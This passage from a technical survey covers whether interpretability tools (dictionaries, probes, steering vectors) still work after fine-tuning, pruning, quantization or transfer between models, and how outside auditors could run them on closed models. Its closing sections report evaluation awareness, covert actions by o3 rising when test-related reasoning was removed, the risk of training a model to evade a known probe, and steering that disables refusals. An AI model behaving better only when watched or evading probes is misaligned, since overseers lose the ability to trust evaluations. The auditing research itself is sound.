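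Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, found a similar contrast after very short training runs. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and applied Google's published dictionaries for the original model, unchanged. Three of the runs used 2,000 examples and the fourth used 50. These are the results at layer 22 of 26, for the largest dictionary:

| Fine-tuning task | Examples | Similarity of activations | Similarity of the dictionary's amounts |
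|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Much of the change came early. In the first task, the similarity of the amounts had fallen to 0.740 after 400 examples. Layer 7 changed far less, ending between 0.87 and 0.95 on the four tasks.

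The two similarity columns can differ this much because activations can have a large component that barely varies, as in the example with cooking and harm. That component keeps the activations' similarity high however much the rest changes. The dictionary's constant absorbs much of it, so the dictionary's amounts reflect the smaller part that changed. Cutoffs can widen the gap, since a slight change is enough to switch off a direction that was only just active.

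Chopra doesn't report reconstruction error, so the results can't show how poorly the dictionary itself fit the model after fine-tuning. They do suggest that fine-tuning can disturb labels with no obvious connection to the task. In the first task, four of the ten most disturbed layer-22 directions had explanations about computer code, though ten is a small sample.

### Pruning

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, usually to save memory. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) pruned two Gemma models and tested Google's dictionaries on them without retraining. They compared magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, with Wanda, which also takes into account the typical size of each weight's inputs.

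| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity | Unexplained variance | Active directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 64 | 1.1% | 11.4 |
| | 30%, magnitude | 333 | 2.4% | 10.0 |
| | 30%, Wanda | 822 | 1.6% | 10.4 |
| | 50%, magnitude | over 1 million | 7.7% | 4.5 |
| | 50%, Wanda | 34,020 | 2.4% | 11.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 410 | 26.7% | 89.4 |
| | 30%, magnitude | 2,359 | 36.9% | 52.9 |
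| | 30%, Wanda | 489 | 28.3% | 93.1 |
| | 50%, Wanda | 904 | 37.3% | 111.9 |

Borobia and colleagues recommend that people who prune with Wanda keep their existing dictionaries, at least up to moderate levels of pruning, and they consider 50% workable. This is hard to accept for Gemma 3, because the pruned model has a perplexity of 34,020 and has more or less lost the ability to predict text. The dictionary still passes both checks, explaining 97.6% of the variance in the model's activations with a normal number of active directions.

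Dictionary fit also did not track model quality in the milder case, where 30% of the weights were removed. Gemma 3 predicted text worse after Wanda pruning than after magnitude pruning, but the dictionary reconstructed its activations better. One likely reason is that, as mentioned earlier, a dictionary can get a good overall quality score by reconstructing a few dominant directions well.

The study doesn't show whether the labels in Google's dictionaries stayed accurate after pruning, because its results on individual directions come from new dictionaries that the team trained on the pruned models.

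### Quantization

Storing a model's numbers at 16-bit precision seems harmless. *How Small Can We Go?* (2026) reports that the Gemma Scope team found a negligible difference in reconstruction when they switched both the model and the dictionary to bfloat16.

*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) measured how lower precision affects each direction in a dictionary. Duan rounded the weights of Gemma 2 2B to between 8 and 4 bits, ran the same 500,000 tokens through each version, and applied one of Google's dictionaries to layer 12. Duan counted a direction as surviving if its activations correlated above 0.9 with the original ones, and as damaged if the correlation was below 0.5.

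| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | In between | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text better, but nearly a fifth of the directions fell below the cutoff. When Duan repeated the perplexity test with longer passages, even the 6-bit version improved. A developer who judged the compressed model only by its predictions would see no reason to recheck the dictionary.

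The improvement is somewhat doubtful because the unrounded model did so badly, with a perplexity of 459 on short passages and 46 on long ones. Borobia and colleagues got 410 for the same model and call it anomalously high. Gemma models handle text badly without a start-of-text token, so a missing one could explain these figures, but neither study establishes the cause. The evidence for the loss of directions is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the perplexity test, although an input problem could have affected both tests.

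The survival figures also depend heavily on the cutoff. In Pythia-70M, a much smaller model, 62% of directions survived at 6 bits with a cutoff of 0.9. The figure would have been 80% with a cutoff of 0.8 and 44% with a cutoff of 0.95.

These results look far worse than the earlier probe results, which showed almost no loss even at 4 bits. Part of the difference is that Duan simulated plain rounding, while the probe tests included methods that choose the rounded values more carefully. Duan also used a stricter standard, by which a direction whose amounts have a correlation of 0.8 with the old ones does not survive, even though it may still be good enough to rank texts.

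Users can predict quite well which labels to distrust. Duan trained a simple classifier on how often and how strongly each direction was active in the original model. Given one Gemma direction that survived 6-bit rounding and one that didn't, the classifier identified the survivor 97% of the time. The best single predictor was a direction's highest recorded activation. Only 5% of the quarter of directions with the lowest peaks survived, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. Pruning damaged mostly the same directions when it harmed the model's predictions about as much as rounding did, so it makes sense to recheck the weakly active directions first after either kind of compression.

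### Reinforcement learning

*SAEPO* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2026) tests an old dictionary indirectly by using dictionaries as part of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems usually gives every token in an answer the same credit, based on whether the final result is right. *SAEPO* compares each token's active directions with those in other attempts at the same problem and gives more credit to tokens that resemble the correct attempts.

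Each dictionary was trained before reinforcement learning began and then kept fixed for 250 or 1,000 training steps, while all of the model's weights were free to change. With Qwen3-1.7B, the method averaged 38.7% on six mathematics tests, compared with 35.6% for ordinary training and 36.5% when it compared raw activations instead of using the dictionary. The fixed dictionary therefore remained useful as the model changed.

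We can learn little about labels from this result, because the method never uses them. It only compares tokens processed by the same version of the model, so it could still have worked if every direction had changed meaning halfway through training. The training also penalized the model for moving too far from its starting point, which probably helped the dictionary keep working. Tsatsos also found that reinforcement learning alone can leave activations almost unchanged, so it may alter them less than many other kinds of update.

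### Retraining a dictionary without losing its labels

A dictionary that no longer fits can be repaired with little additional training. In the 2024 tests, researchers took the dictionary for pretrained Mistral-7B and trained it further on 5 million activations from the chat version. It then rebuilt chat activations, including the extremely long vectors that the old dictionary couldn't handle, about as well as a dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million. Google later used the same approach at a much larger scale for the chat dictionaries in Gemma Scope 2.

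Starting from the old dictionary also leaves fewer directions to explain again. Two dictionaries trained on the same model with different random starting values can have quite different directions. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that two such dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their directions. Borobia and colleagues, using a stricter matching rule and smaller models, found that 1% to 4% were shared. Someone who retrains from scratch would therefore have to explain most of the directions again, even if the model hadn't changed.

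The same team also trained new dictionaries on pruned models, apparently from the same random starting values as the dictionaries for the original models. After Wanda had removed 30% of the weights, 67% of the directions matched those in the original dictionary for Gemma 3 1B, and 79% did for Gemma 2 2B. Training on an unchanged model from different starting values changed the dictionary far more than pruning the model did.

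However, a matching direction doesn't guarantee that the old label still fits. The 2024 researchers say they didn't check how interpretable their repaired dictionary was. Anyone who retrains a dictionary could run the same text through the old model and dictionary and the new ones, keep the labels of directions whose activation strengths still correlate well, and write new explanations for the rest. This would require the old model or its saved activations, as realignment does for probes.

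### Steering vectors

None of the dictionary studies above applies a steering vector built for one version of a model to a later version and measures both the intended effect and the side effects, so the evidence is limited. Geometry still gives a rough idea of what to expect.

As in the 70-degree example, an old vector pushes partly sideways once an update has turned the direction of the property. After a turn of θ, adding the vector gives cos θ of the intended push and a sideways push of sin θ, while removing the old direction leaves sin²θ of the property behind. The earlier figures for how far unsafe-prompt directions turned, 17 to 35 degrees, would give these results:

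| Turn | Intended push when adding | Sideways push | Left behind when removing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17° | 96% | 29% | 9% |
| 35° | 82% | 57% | 33% |

A user who adds a vector can make up for the turn by increasing α, but this also increases the sideways push. At 35 degrees, restoring the full effect takes 22% more strength and produces a sideways push 70% as large as the intended one. Removing a direction involves no adjustable strength, so about a third of the property would remain. These figures assume that steering directions turn as much as probe directions do, which may be wrong.

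The effect of steering can also change when the direction stays the same, because activations may get longer or later layers may respond differently to the push. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from the pretraining of Pythia-1B. The model's final internal state for "The keys to the cabinet" after 1,000 training steps favored "is" as the next word when combined with the output matrix from that step, but "are" when combined with the output matrix from the end of training. Pushing that state along a fixed direction would raise the scores of different words under the two matrices. In the Pythia models, most of this reorganization happened in the first 1% or so of pretraining, so it is probably a minor problem for updates to a finished model.

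The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment on refusals by Galichin and colleagues. They built steering vectors for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B from directions in a dictionary for the pretrained model. They selected the directions that were most active on harmful requests compared with harmless ones, once using the chat model's activations and once using the pretrained model's. They then combined 64 directions from each list to match the chat model's real refusal direction as closely as possible.

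| | Directions chosen from the chat model | Directions chosen from the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the real refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Safe answers to harmful requests after removal (originally 100%) | about 10% | about 70% |
| Refusals of harmless requests after addition | about 50% | under 5% |

The old dictionary's directions could still steer the new model very effectively. But refusal directions picked before the update would mostly have been the wrong ones, as only five of the 64 were on both lists. Even the second vector used information from the updated model, because the team fitted both vectors to the chat model's refusal direction. The experiment also compares a pretrained model that had little training to refuse with one trained to do so, so a vector might carry over better between two chat models. The two scores cover only safety and refusals,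 so they don't show what else the steering changed.

Borobia and colleagues ran a related test on models before and after pruning. They rebuilt an activation with a single direction removed and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. After pruning, the average change fell from 0.695 to 0.268 in Gemma 3 1B and rose slightly in Llama 3.2 1B. The drop in Gemma doesn't necessarily show that pruning weakens steering, because directions that survived pruning and directions that didn't gave almost identical results (0.695 and 0.696 in the unpruned Gemma 3). The figures may mostly reflect the dictionary's own reconstruction error.

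Before reusing a steering vector, it would be sensible to run the same prompts at several strengths on both versions of the model, along with some ordinary tasks that the steering shouldn't affect.

### When reuse is likely to be safe

Similar activations suggest that a dictionary will still work on an updated model, but they don't guarantee it. The mathematics version of Mistral-7B and the first of the Gemma 3 fine-tunes each had activations with a similarity of about 0.96 to those of the original model. In Mistral, the amounts of a typical dictionary direction had a correlation of 0.96 with the old amounts, but in Gemma the similarity between old and new amounts was only 0.557.

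Some of the gap between these last two figures arises because the studies calculated them differently. One study followed a single direction across many tokens, and the other compared all the directions at one token. The Mistral dictionary was also smaller and read layer 8 of 32, while the Gemma dictionary read a layer near the end of the model, where fine-tuning had changed the amounts most.

The choice of test text may matter even more. The Mistral test used the kind of general text on which the dictionary was trained, while the Gemma test used examples of the task the model had just learned. An update presumably changes a model most on the text it was meant to affect, which is often the text auditors want to examine. For example, someone checking whether safety training worked would run harmful requests through the model, and a dictionary that still works well on encyclopedia articles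 could mislead them on those requests.

These results suggest that an old dictionary will probably still work after the model is rounded to 8 bits. It also has a good chance of working after light fine-tuning if the user reads an early or middle layer on ordinary text. It needs new checks after coarser rounding or large changes to the weights, or when it is used on late layers. How strict those checks need to be depends on the use. Someone comparing tokens within one model can tolerate labels that have become less accurate, but an auditor who reports that a "deception" direction did not activate depends entirely on that label being right.

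That auditor doesn't have to recheck all 262,000 directions, only the few that matter. For each of these, the dictionary's maker could publish texts that should activate the direction and similar texts that shouldn't, and the auditor could run them on the updated model. The auditor should also look at which new texts now activate the direction most strongly, because the published texts can't show that it has gained a second meaning.

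## Carrying an artifact over to a different model

An updated model keeps most of the coordinates of the model it was trained from, so old artifacts often still partly work on it. Two models that different companies trained from scratch have no such connection, so using an artifact from one on the other requires translating between them. One way is to learn a map from one model's activations to the other's. Another is to describe each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of example texts, since those angles can be similar in both models even when the coordinates are not.

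### Why the file doesn't work as it is

Models can differ in depth as well as width, and layer 20 of a 26-layer model has no exact counterpart in a 42-layer one. Even when two models match in both, a probe trained on one may not work on the other. Bakker and Louizos tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and 32 layers each. Across their multiple-choice tasks, probes moved from one model to the other had an average AUROC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance. One Llama probe, which predicted the correct answers to science questions, scored 0.20 on Mistral, meaning it ranked about four in five pairs of positive and negative examples in the wrong order.

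### Learning a map between two models

In model stitching, a researcher runs the same text through models A and B and fits a function that turns A's activations into B's. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used affine maps, which multiply an activation by a matrix and add a fixed list of numbers. They fitted one map from the smaller model up to the larger one and another back down:

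h_B ≈ M_up h_A + c_up

h_A ≈ M_down h_B + c_down

Training minimizes the squared error of both maps, with a penalty if mapping an activation to the larger model and back doesn't return the original. This is much like realignment after an update, except that the two models can have different widths. The chosen layer of the smaller model was paired with the layer of the larger one whose activations were most closely related to it. Layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, for example, was paired with layer 33 of Gemma 2 9B.

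With the maps in hand, converting an artifact is a matter of arithmetic. A probe for A can read B if somebody first brings B's activation down:

score = w·(M_down h_B + c_down) + b

Multiplying this out gives a new probe for B, with weights M_downᵀw and constant w·c_down + b. A steering vector goes the other way and becomes M_up v. It doesn't need c_up, because it is a change to an activation and not an activation itself. A dictionary uses both maps, since it reads and writes:

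W_enc' = W_enc M_down, b_enc' = W_enc c_down + b_enc

W_dec' = M_up W_dec, b_dec' = M_up b_dec + c_up

The result is an ordinary dictionary file for B, and its users need neither model A nor the maps.

### Moving dictionaries

The converted dictionaries were poor. Here is how each did on its own model and then on the larger one, without further training:

| Dictionary moved | Unexplained variance | Loss added by the dictionary |
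|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 17% → 52% | 0.36 → 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 11% → 39% | 0.08 → 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 21% → 42% | 0.50 → 0.85 |

Part of the reason is that activations have 2,304 dimensions in Gemma 2 2B and 3,584 in the 9B model, so a dictionary that passes everything through the smaller model's space misses at least 1,280 of the larger model's dimensions.

Transferred artifacts work much better as a starting point for training. In the Pythia models, Chen and colleagues needed 30% to 50% less computation to reach about 90% explained variance than when they started from random numbers. Fitting the maps took only about 1% as much computation as a full training run. The directions also moved less during training than from a random start, which should help with keeping the old labels.

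The often-quoted 50% saving is therefore the largest in the range, and applies to a model with 160 million weights. It also assumes that the small model's dictionary already exists. By the paper's estimates, fully training that dictionary costs about two thirds as much as training one for the larger model, so anyone who trained it just for this purpose would probably spend more than they saved. The method makes most sense when someone else has already published the small model's dictionary.

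Directions for sentence structure, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred between models fairly consistently. Directions for subject matter mostly transferred either very well or very badly, so an auditor who needs one particular concept can't rely on the average result.

Another approach is to train one dictionary for several models from the beginning. *SharedSAE* (2026) gives each of four models with about a billion weights its own small encoder and decoder, which connect it to a common dictionary. New models can be added later without changing the dictionary or its descriptions. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) has a similar design with 32,768 directions, 32 of them active at a time. On the same text, any two of its original models shared about 24 of their 32 active directions, as did pairs that included a model added later. If this works on larger models, people could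 label one dictionary and reuse the labels widely, but somebody with access to each new model's activations would still have to train its adapter.

### Moving steering vectors

Chen and colleagues made steering vectors that cause Gemma 2 2B to answer in a particular language, then moved them to the 9B model. For comparison, they made vectors directly on the 9B model. Neither kind of prompt asked for the language. These are the shares of 163 answers that came out in it:

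| Language | Vector made on the 9B model | Vector moved from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 55% | 0% |
| French | 9% | 69% |

Vectors for languages common in web text moved better, perhaps because the maps were fitted on mostly English web text with very little Greek or Czech. The French result is odd, and the 9B model's own vectors also failed for Italian, Dutch and Portuguese, where the moved ones worked in more than half of answers. These failures make the moved vectors look better on average than they would against a working baseline.

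Vectors for following formatting instructions did worse. Chen and colleagues suspect the chat template, because they computed those vectors at the end of a templated prompt, and the data used to fit the maps didn't include the template's special tokens. Anyone fitting a map for a chat model should include templated chats in the data.

Other studies moved steering vectors within a family. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, moved a vector for dogs from a 2B Gemma model to a 9B one, which continued an unrelated text with a dog-catcher and fleas. They propose that models with the same tokenizer and training data represent the same features, each in its own smaller space, so an affine map can connect those spaces. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models.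 Its map connects the tables the models use to turn their final activations into word scores, so fitting it requires the weights but no activations.

The largest jump in model size is in *VERS* (2026), which transferred a direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights to models with up to 235 billion. At every size, steering along that direction shortened the model's reasoning and reduced the number of paragraphs expressing doubt. The steering strength had to be tuned separately for each model, which requires running the larger model with steering many times.

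### A closer fit can give a worse probe

A map can predict activations accurately and still not move artifacts well. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) tested a map that predicted the second model's activations with a cosine similarity of about 0.97, but inserting the mapped activations into that model didn't improve its answers at all. The experiment covered only one pair of models and one kind of task.

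*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) found the same problem with probes, on a much wider range of models. They moved probes between six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, using the same 600 unlabelled sentences to fit each map from one model's activations to another's. A map that could only rotate activations, not stretch them, moved probes better than more flexible maps. The flexible maps predicted the activations more accurately, but they shrank some directions far more than others and so distorted the directions the probes used.

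The simplest probes, which set w to the difference between the average positive and average negative activations, also transferred best. Ordinary classifiers can gain accuracy on the model they were trained on by relying on directions along which activations vary very little, but those gains tend to disappear on a different model.

The moved probes detected properties of the prompt nearly as well as new ones. They distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones that sound alarming with an AUROC of 0.97, against 0.98 for a probe trained on the target model. They were worse at predicting sycophancy, meaning whether the target model would change its answer to agree with the user. On this task, AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for the simple probes and from 0.82 to 0.62 for ordinary ones. This is partly because the models change their answers on different prompts, so what a probe learns from one model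 is partly wrong for another.

### Describing activations by their angles to anchors

The second approach doesn't fit a map. *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) introduced the idea of describing an activation by its similarity to those of a fixed set of examples, called anchors. Bakker and Louizos adapted it for probes on language models. For an input x and anchors a₁ to a_k, they compute

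r_i(x) = arccos( g(x)·g(a_i) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a_i)‖) )

where g(x) is the list made by joining the activations from every layer end to end. Each r_i is the angle between the input and one anchor. Every model gets the same k numbers in the same order, whatever its width or depth, and nobody has to decide which layers correspond. The probe is then an ordinary linear one that reads r in place of h.

Here is a small example with two anchors, a bread recipe and a recipe for poison. Model A's activations have two numbers and model B's have three:

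| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread anchor | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Poison anchor | (0, 1) | (0, 3, 0) |
| New prompt | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 1) |
| Angle to bread | 63° | 66° |
| Angle to poison | 27° | 35° |

The method depends on both models arranging texts in roughly the same way. Suppose a probe trained on A subtracts the second angle from the first and flags anything above zero. The new prompt scores 37 on A and 31 on B (the angles in the table are rounded), so the probe flags it on both, although its coordinates in the two models are very different. If the prompt's coordinates in B had been (1, 1, 2), the angles would have been 35° and 66°, and the probe would have missed it without any sign of a fault.

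Rotating a model's residual stream doesn't change these angles, as long as the user also runs the anchors through the rotated model. An anchored probe can therefore still work after the kind of compression that breaks an ordinary probe.

### How well anchored probes move

Bakker and Louizos used 300 anchors for multiple-choice questions and mathematics, and 600 for safety. For multiple-choice questions and safety, they used six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and for mathematics, four models with up to 12 billion. They treated each model in turn as the target. To choose a probe for it, they tested each of the other models' probes on the remaining models and took the best, so they needed no labels from the target.

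| What the probe predicts | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe, moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, science questions (SciQ) | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Correct answer, general knowledge (MMLU) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct answer, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply (BeaverTails) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
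| Unsafe reply (Toxic-chat) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a mathematics solution will be correct (MATH-500) | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

In their headline result, moved probes keep at least 85% of the AUROC above chance in every group of tasks. They subtract 0.5 from both scores before dividing, then average over the tasks in each group. On TruthfulQA alone, the moved probes kept only 59%. Most of that loss came from one target model, Llama-3.2-3B, on which all five moved probes were near chance. A probe trained on that model worked well, so the model contained the information but the moved probes couldn't detect it.

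The losses are larger at a fixed false-positive rate. When 10% of safe replies were wrongly flagged, anchored probes caught 82% of unsafe replies in BeaverTails if they were trained on the model they were tested on, and 64% if they were moved from another model. Even the 64% overstates how well moved probes work, because finding the threshold that gives a 10% rate requires labels from the target model.

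Results were also uneven on models from outside the pools. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, moved probes predicted correct answers to multiple-choice questions with an AUROC of 0.944. On mathematics they scored 0.524, close to chance, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS itself scored 0.787. The direction of the move also mattered. A BeaverTails probe moved from Llama-3.1-8B to Mistral-7B scored 0.829, but one moved the other way scored 0.429.

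One result suggests that probes built on small models can work well on larger ones. On a broader set of MMLU questions, a probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion weights scored only 0.682 on that model but 0.948 on the 70B model, close to the 0.960 of a probe trained on the 70B model itself. The 70B model's probe performed at chance on the 1B model.

Alpman and Altun found that their rotations outperformed this method by 0.11 AUROC for ordinary classifiers and 0.19 for the simple difference-of-averages probes. They apparently used general sentences as anchors, whereas Bakker and Louizos drew theirs from each task's data, so the comparison may somewhat understate how well anchors work. A rotation also takes less compute to run because it reads one layer instead of all of them.

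Anchors can also protect a probe when its own model changes. Bakker and Louizos trained probes for unsafe requests on two Qwen2.5 models, fine-tuned the models on refusals, and measured how much AUROC the old probes lost:

| Model | Ordinary probe | Anchored, one layer | Anchored, six layers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080–0.098 | 0.040–0.074 | 0.033–0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048–0.081 | 0.065–0.130 | 0.001–0.012 |

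The results in the last column are impressive, but anchors may not explain all of the improvement. With only one layer, anchors worsened the results on the 7B model, and the test didn't include an ordinary probe that read all six layers together. Rerunning the anchors through the updated model didn't reliably help and sometimes increased the loss. The test also measured only AUROC, so the old thresholds may still have failed.

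### From open models to a closed one

These methods could be combined to audit a closed model. The auditor builds a probe on open models, where labels and activations are easy to get, and checks it on several others. Someone then runs the anchors and the test inputs through the closed model and records its activations. This is the only step that needs the developer's cooperation, and it needs no labels. The auditor then applies the finished probe. The developer could even compute the angles itself and hand over only 300 or 600 numbers per input, which would hide the model's width and depth but require the auditor to trust that the numbers were computed correctly.

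For many properties, moving a probe to another model isn't worth the effort. Whether a request is harmful depends on the request itself, so an auditor with labelled requests can run them through the closed model and train a new probe there. Alpman and Altun say retraining is usually preferable when the labelled texts are available. Their moved probes did about as well as new ones trained on 4 to 57 labelled examples from the target model, depending on the task. An auditor who only needs to know whether a prompt is harmful could also give it to an open model and read that model's activations, without any access to the closed one.

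Moving a probe is more useful when the labelled texts are private, or when the property belongs to the closed model and doesn't show in its output. For example, an auditor might want to know whether a model's answer conflicts with what it has stored internally. Researchers can deliberately train this behavior into an open model and label it, but nobody has the labels for the closed model, so they can't train a new probe there and can't easily check a moved one. The sycophancy results are a reason for caution, since a probe for one model's behavior may not suit another's even when the map is good.

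An auditor can measure how similarly the two models arrange the anchors without labels, but this similarity was a weak predictor of how well moved probes worked in Bakker and Louizos's tests. Across 90 combinations of models, data and random seeds, its correlation with the moved probes' AUROC was only 0.15. Moved probes tended to work better on target models that answered more questions correctly, but measuring that accuracy requires labels.

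The auditor could instead move a second probe, for a property with known labels, and test it on the new model. Failure would be a good reason to distrust the whole procedure, but success would be weaker evidence in its favor. On GPT-OSS, such a test would have succeeded on multiple-choice questions even though the mathematics probe performed at chance.

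## Ways to run an artifact on a model the auditor cannot hold

An artifact needs activations, but the ordinary interface to a closed model returns only text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few possible next tokens. So the developer has to take part in the audit. It can send activations to the auditor, run a file the auditor supplies, or put the model on a machine that neither side can spy on. These options differ in who learns what and in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

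### The developer sends activations

In the simplest arrangement, the auditor keeps the artifact and sends the developer prompts and the name of a hook point. The developer runs the model, records the activations there and sends them back, so it sees the prompts but never the artifact. At a width of 4,096 and 16-bit precision, the activations for 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens take up about 4 gigabytes. If the artifact is a probe that averages activations over tokens, the developer can average them first and send about 8 megabytes.

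The auditor has to trust that the numbers came from the right model, layer and prompts. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested whether an auditor could catch a developer who secretly reports the response to a different input. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a developer who answered each query with either the true response or the response to a similar input that the classifier put in the opposite class. A detector that saw only the classifier's final answers did no better than chance. On average, its AUROC rose by 0.08 when it also saw the raw score behind each answer, by another 0.06 with the last hidden layer, and by another 0.05 with the first. The middle layer added almost nothing.

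The average AUROC is still only about 0.7, and these classifiers took just five numbers as input, so the result may not carry over to language models. But it suggests asking for activations from an early layer as well as from the one the probe reads. In most current language models, the residual stream before the first layer depends only on the token, so an auditor who received it could check that the same token always gives the same list of numbers. However, each list is a row of the model's weights, which gives the developer a good reason to refuse.

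### The developer runs the auditor's probe

The auditor can instead send the probe along with the prompts, and the developer returns one score per prompt. This requires a probe that fits a model the auditor has never read. The auditor could send labelled prompts and have the developer fit a probe to them, or use an anchored probe, for which the developer computes the angles.

Returning only probe scores reveals much less than returning the activation, but only if the developer limits the number of probes. A probe with weights w = (1, 0, 0, …) and bias b = 0 returns the first number in the activation, so 4,096 such probes, one for each number, return all of a 4,096-number activation.

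This is riskier for the auditor, because a developer who has the probe knows which direction it reads and could train the next version of the model to score low on it. The developer could also easily make up the scores. The auditor can partly check for this by sending three probes with weights w₁, w₂ and 0.3w₁ + 0.7w₂, all with b = 0. Because a linear probe's score is linear in its weights, the third score must equal 0.3 times the first plus 0.7 times the second. This would catch a developer who made up numbers carelessly, but not one who computed them properly from a different model.

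### The developer lends its own artifacts

Closed labs already have probes and dictionaries for their own models. An outsider could send inputs to these tools and receive the readings, without training anything or seeing any activations.

The readings can include things that the model's text leaves out. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes how Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in its model Mythos Preview, meaning that the model recognizes when it is being tested. The model mentioned such awareness in 0.8% of cases, while probes and a tool that describes activations in words found signs of it in 6.5%. Apollo proposes that outside evaluators get tools equivalent to those the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need them. Apollo has an interest in deeper access because it evaluates models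 for AI companies, but the proposal seems reasonable.

Auditors have to rely on the developer's labels and its choice of what to lend. Goodfire removed directions for harmful content from its public dictionaries, and a lab could do the same without announcing it. Auditors can test a borrowed probe on their own labelled inputs, but they can't easily notice that a dictionary lacks a direction.

### Steerable endpoints

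A steerable endpoint is an interface that applies steering vectors for an outsider. The auditor sends a prompt, the name of a vector and a strength α. The developer's server adds the vector at its hook point for each token and returns the model's text.

Apollo Research wants such endpoints because a model that recognizes a test may behave better during it. When Anthropic suppressed representations of evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misaligned behavior became more common. Similarly, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when Apollo and OpenAI removed the parts of its written reasoning that concerned evaluation.

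If the developer offers a fixed menu of vectors, the auditor doesn't need to know the model's coordinates, but can't inspect the vectors either. The auditor can still check that the model behaves normally at α = 0. The menu should also include random vectors of the same length, because adding any large enough vector can disrupt a model, and the auditor needs to know how much of the change comes from the chosen vector's direction.

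Developers have reason to be careful about letting auditors steer a model. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-funded study that drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, rates permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. That category seems too broad because it combines steering with rewriting the weights. Altered weights affect every later user, while a steering vector lasts only for one request. Steering can still disable safeguards, as the Gemma experiment with refusal directions showed, but limiting auditors to a menu of approved vectors would avoid most of that danger.

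### Sending code to the model

The arrangements so far require the developer to build something for each kind of request. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a more general system. NNsight is a programming library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service, funded by the US National Science Foundation, that runs large open models for researchers. An experiment works like this:

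1. The researcher writes code as if the model were on their own computer, for example "take the output of layer 18, multiply it by w, and save the result".
2. NNsight doesn't run the code. It records the operations as a graph that shows which values to read from the model and which to write back into it.
3. It turns the graph into a text file and sends this to NDIF with the prompt.
4. NDIF already has the model loaded. It runs the model and carries out the researcher's operations at the right points along the way.
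5. Only the values that the researcher marked for saving come back.

The server can therefore return a probe's score as a single number without sending the activations. The same method also allows steering. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B completed "The truth is the" with "lie" after researchers set three of its neurons to 10.

The graph also lets many people share one copy of a model, because each user's changes apply only to that user's requests. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, accepts arbitrary code, so every user needs a separate copy.

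NDIF can't give access to closed models such as Claude, though Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that companies could adopt the design for theirs. They would have to change it somewhat, because to send a request, an NNsight user first downloads a description of the model that leaves out the weights but includes the layers and their sizes, which closed developers often keep secret. Users can also work with a copy of the parameters, so a closed version would have to stop them from saving the parameters. The safest version would probably offer a few hook points under made-up names and limit how much data each request can return. The auditor would still have to trust the operator, who sees the prompts and code and chooses which model to load.

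### Sealed computing environments

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter what runs inside. The developer supplies the weights, and the auditor supplies the prompts and the artifact. Both approve the program that uses them, and it outputs only the agreed results.

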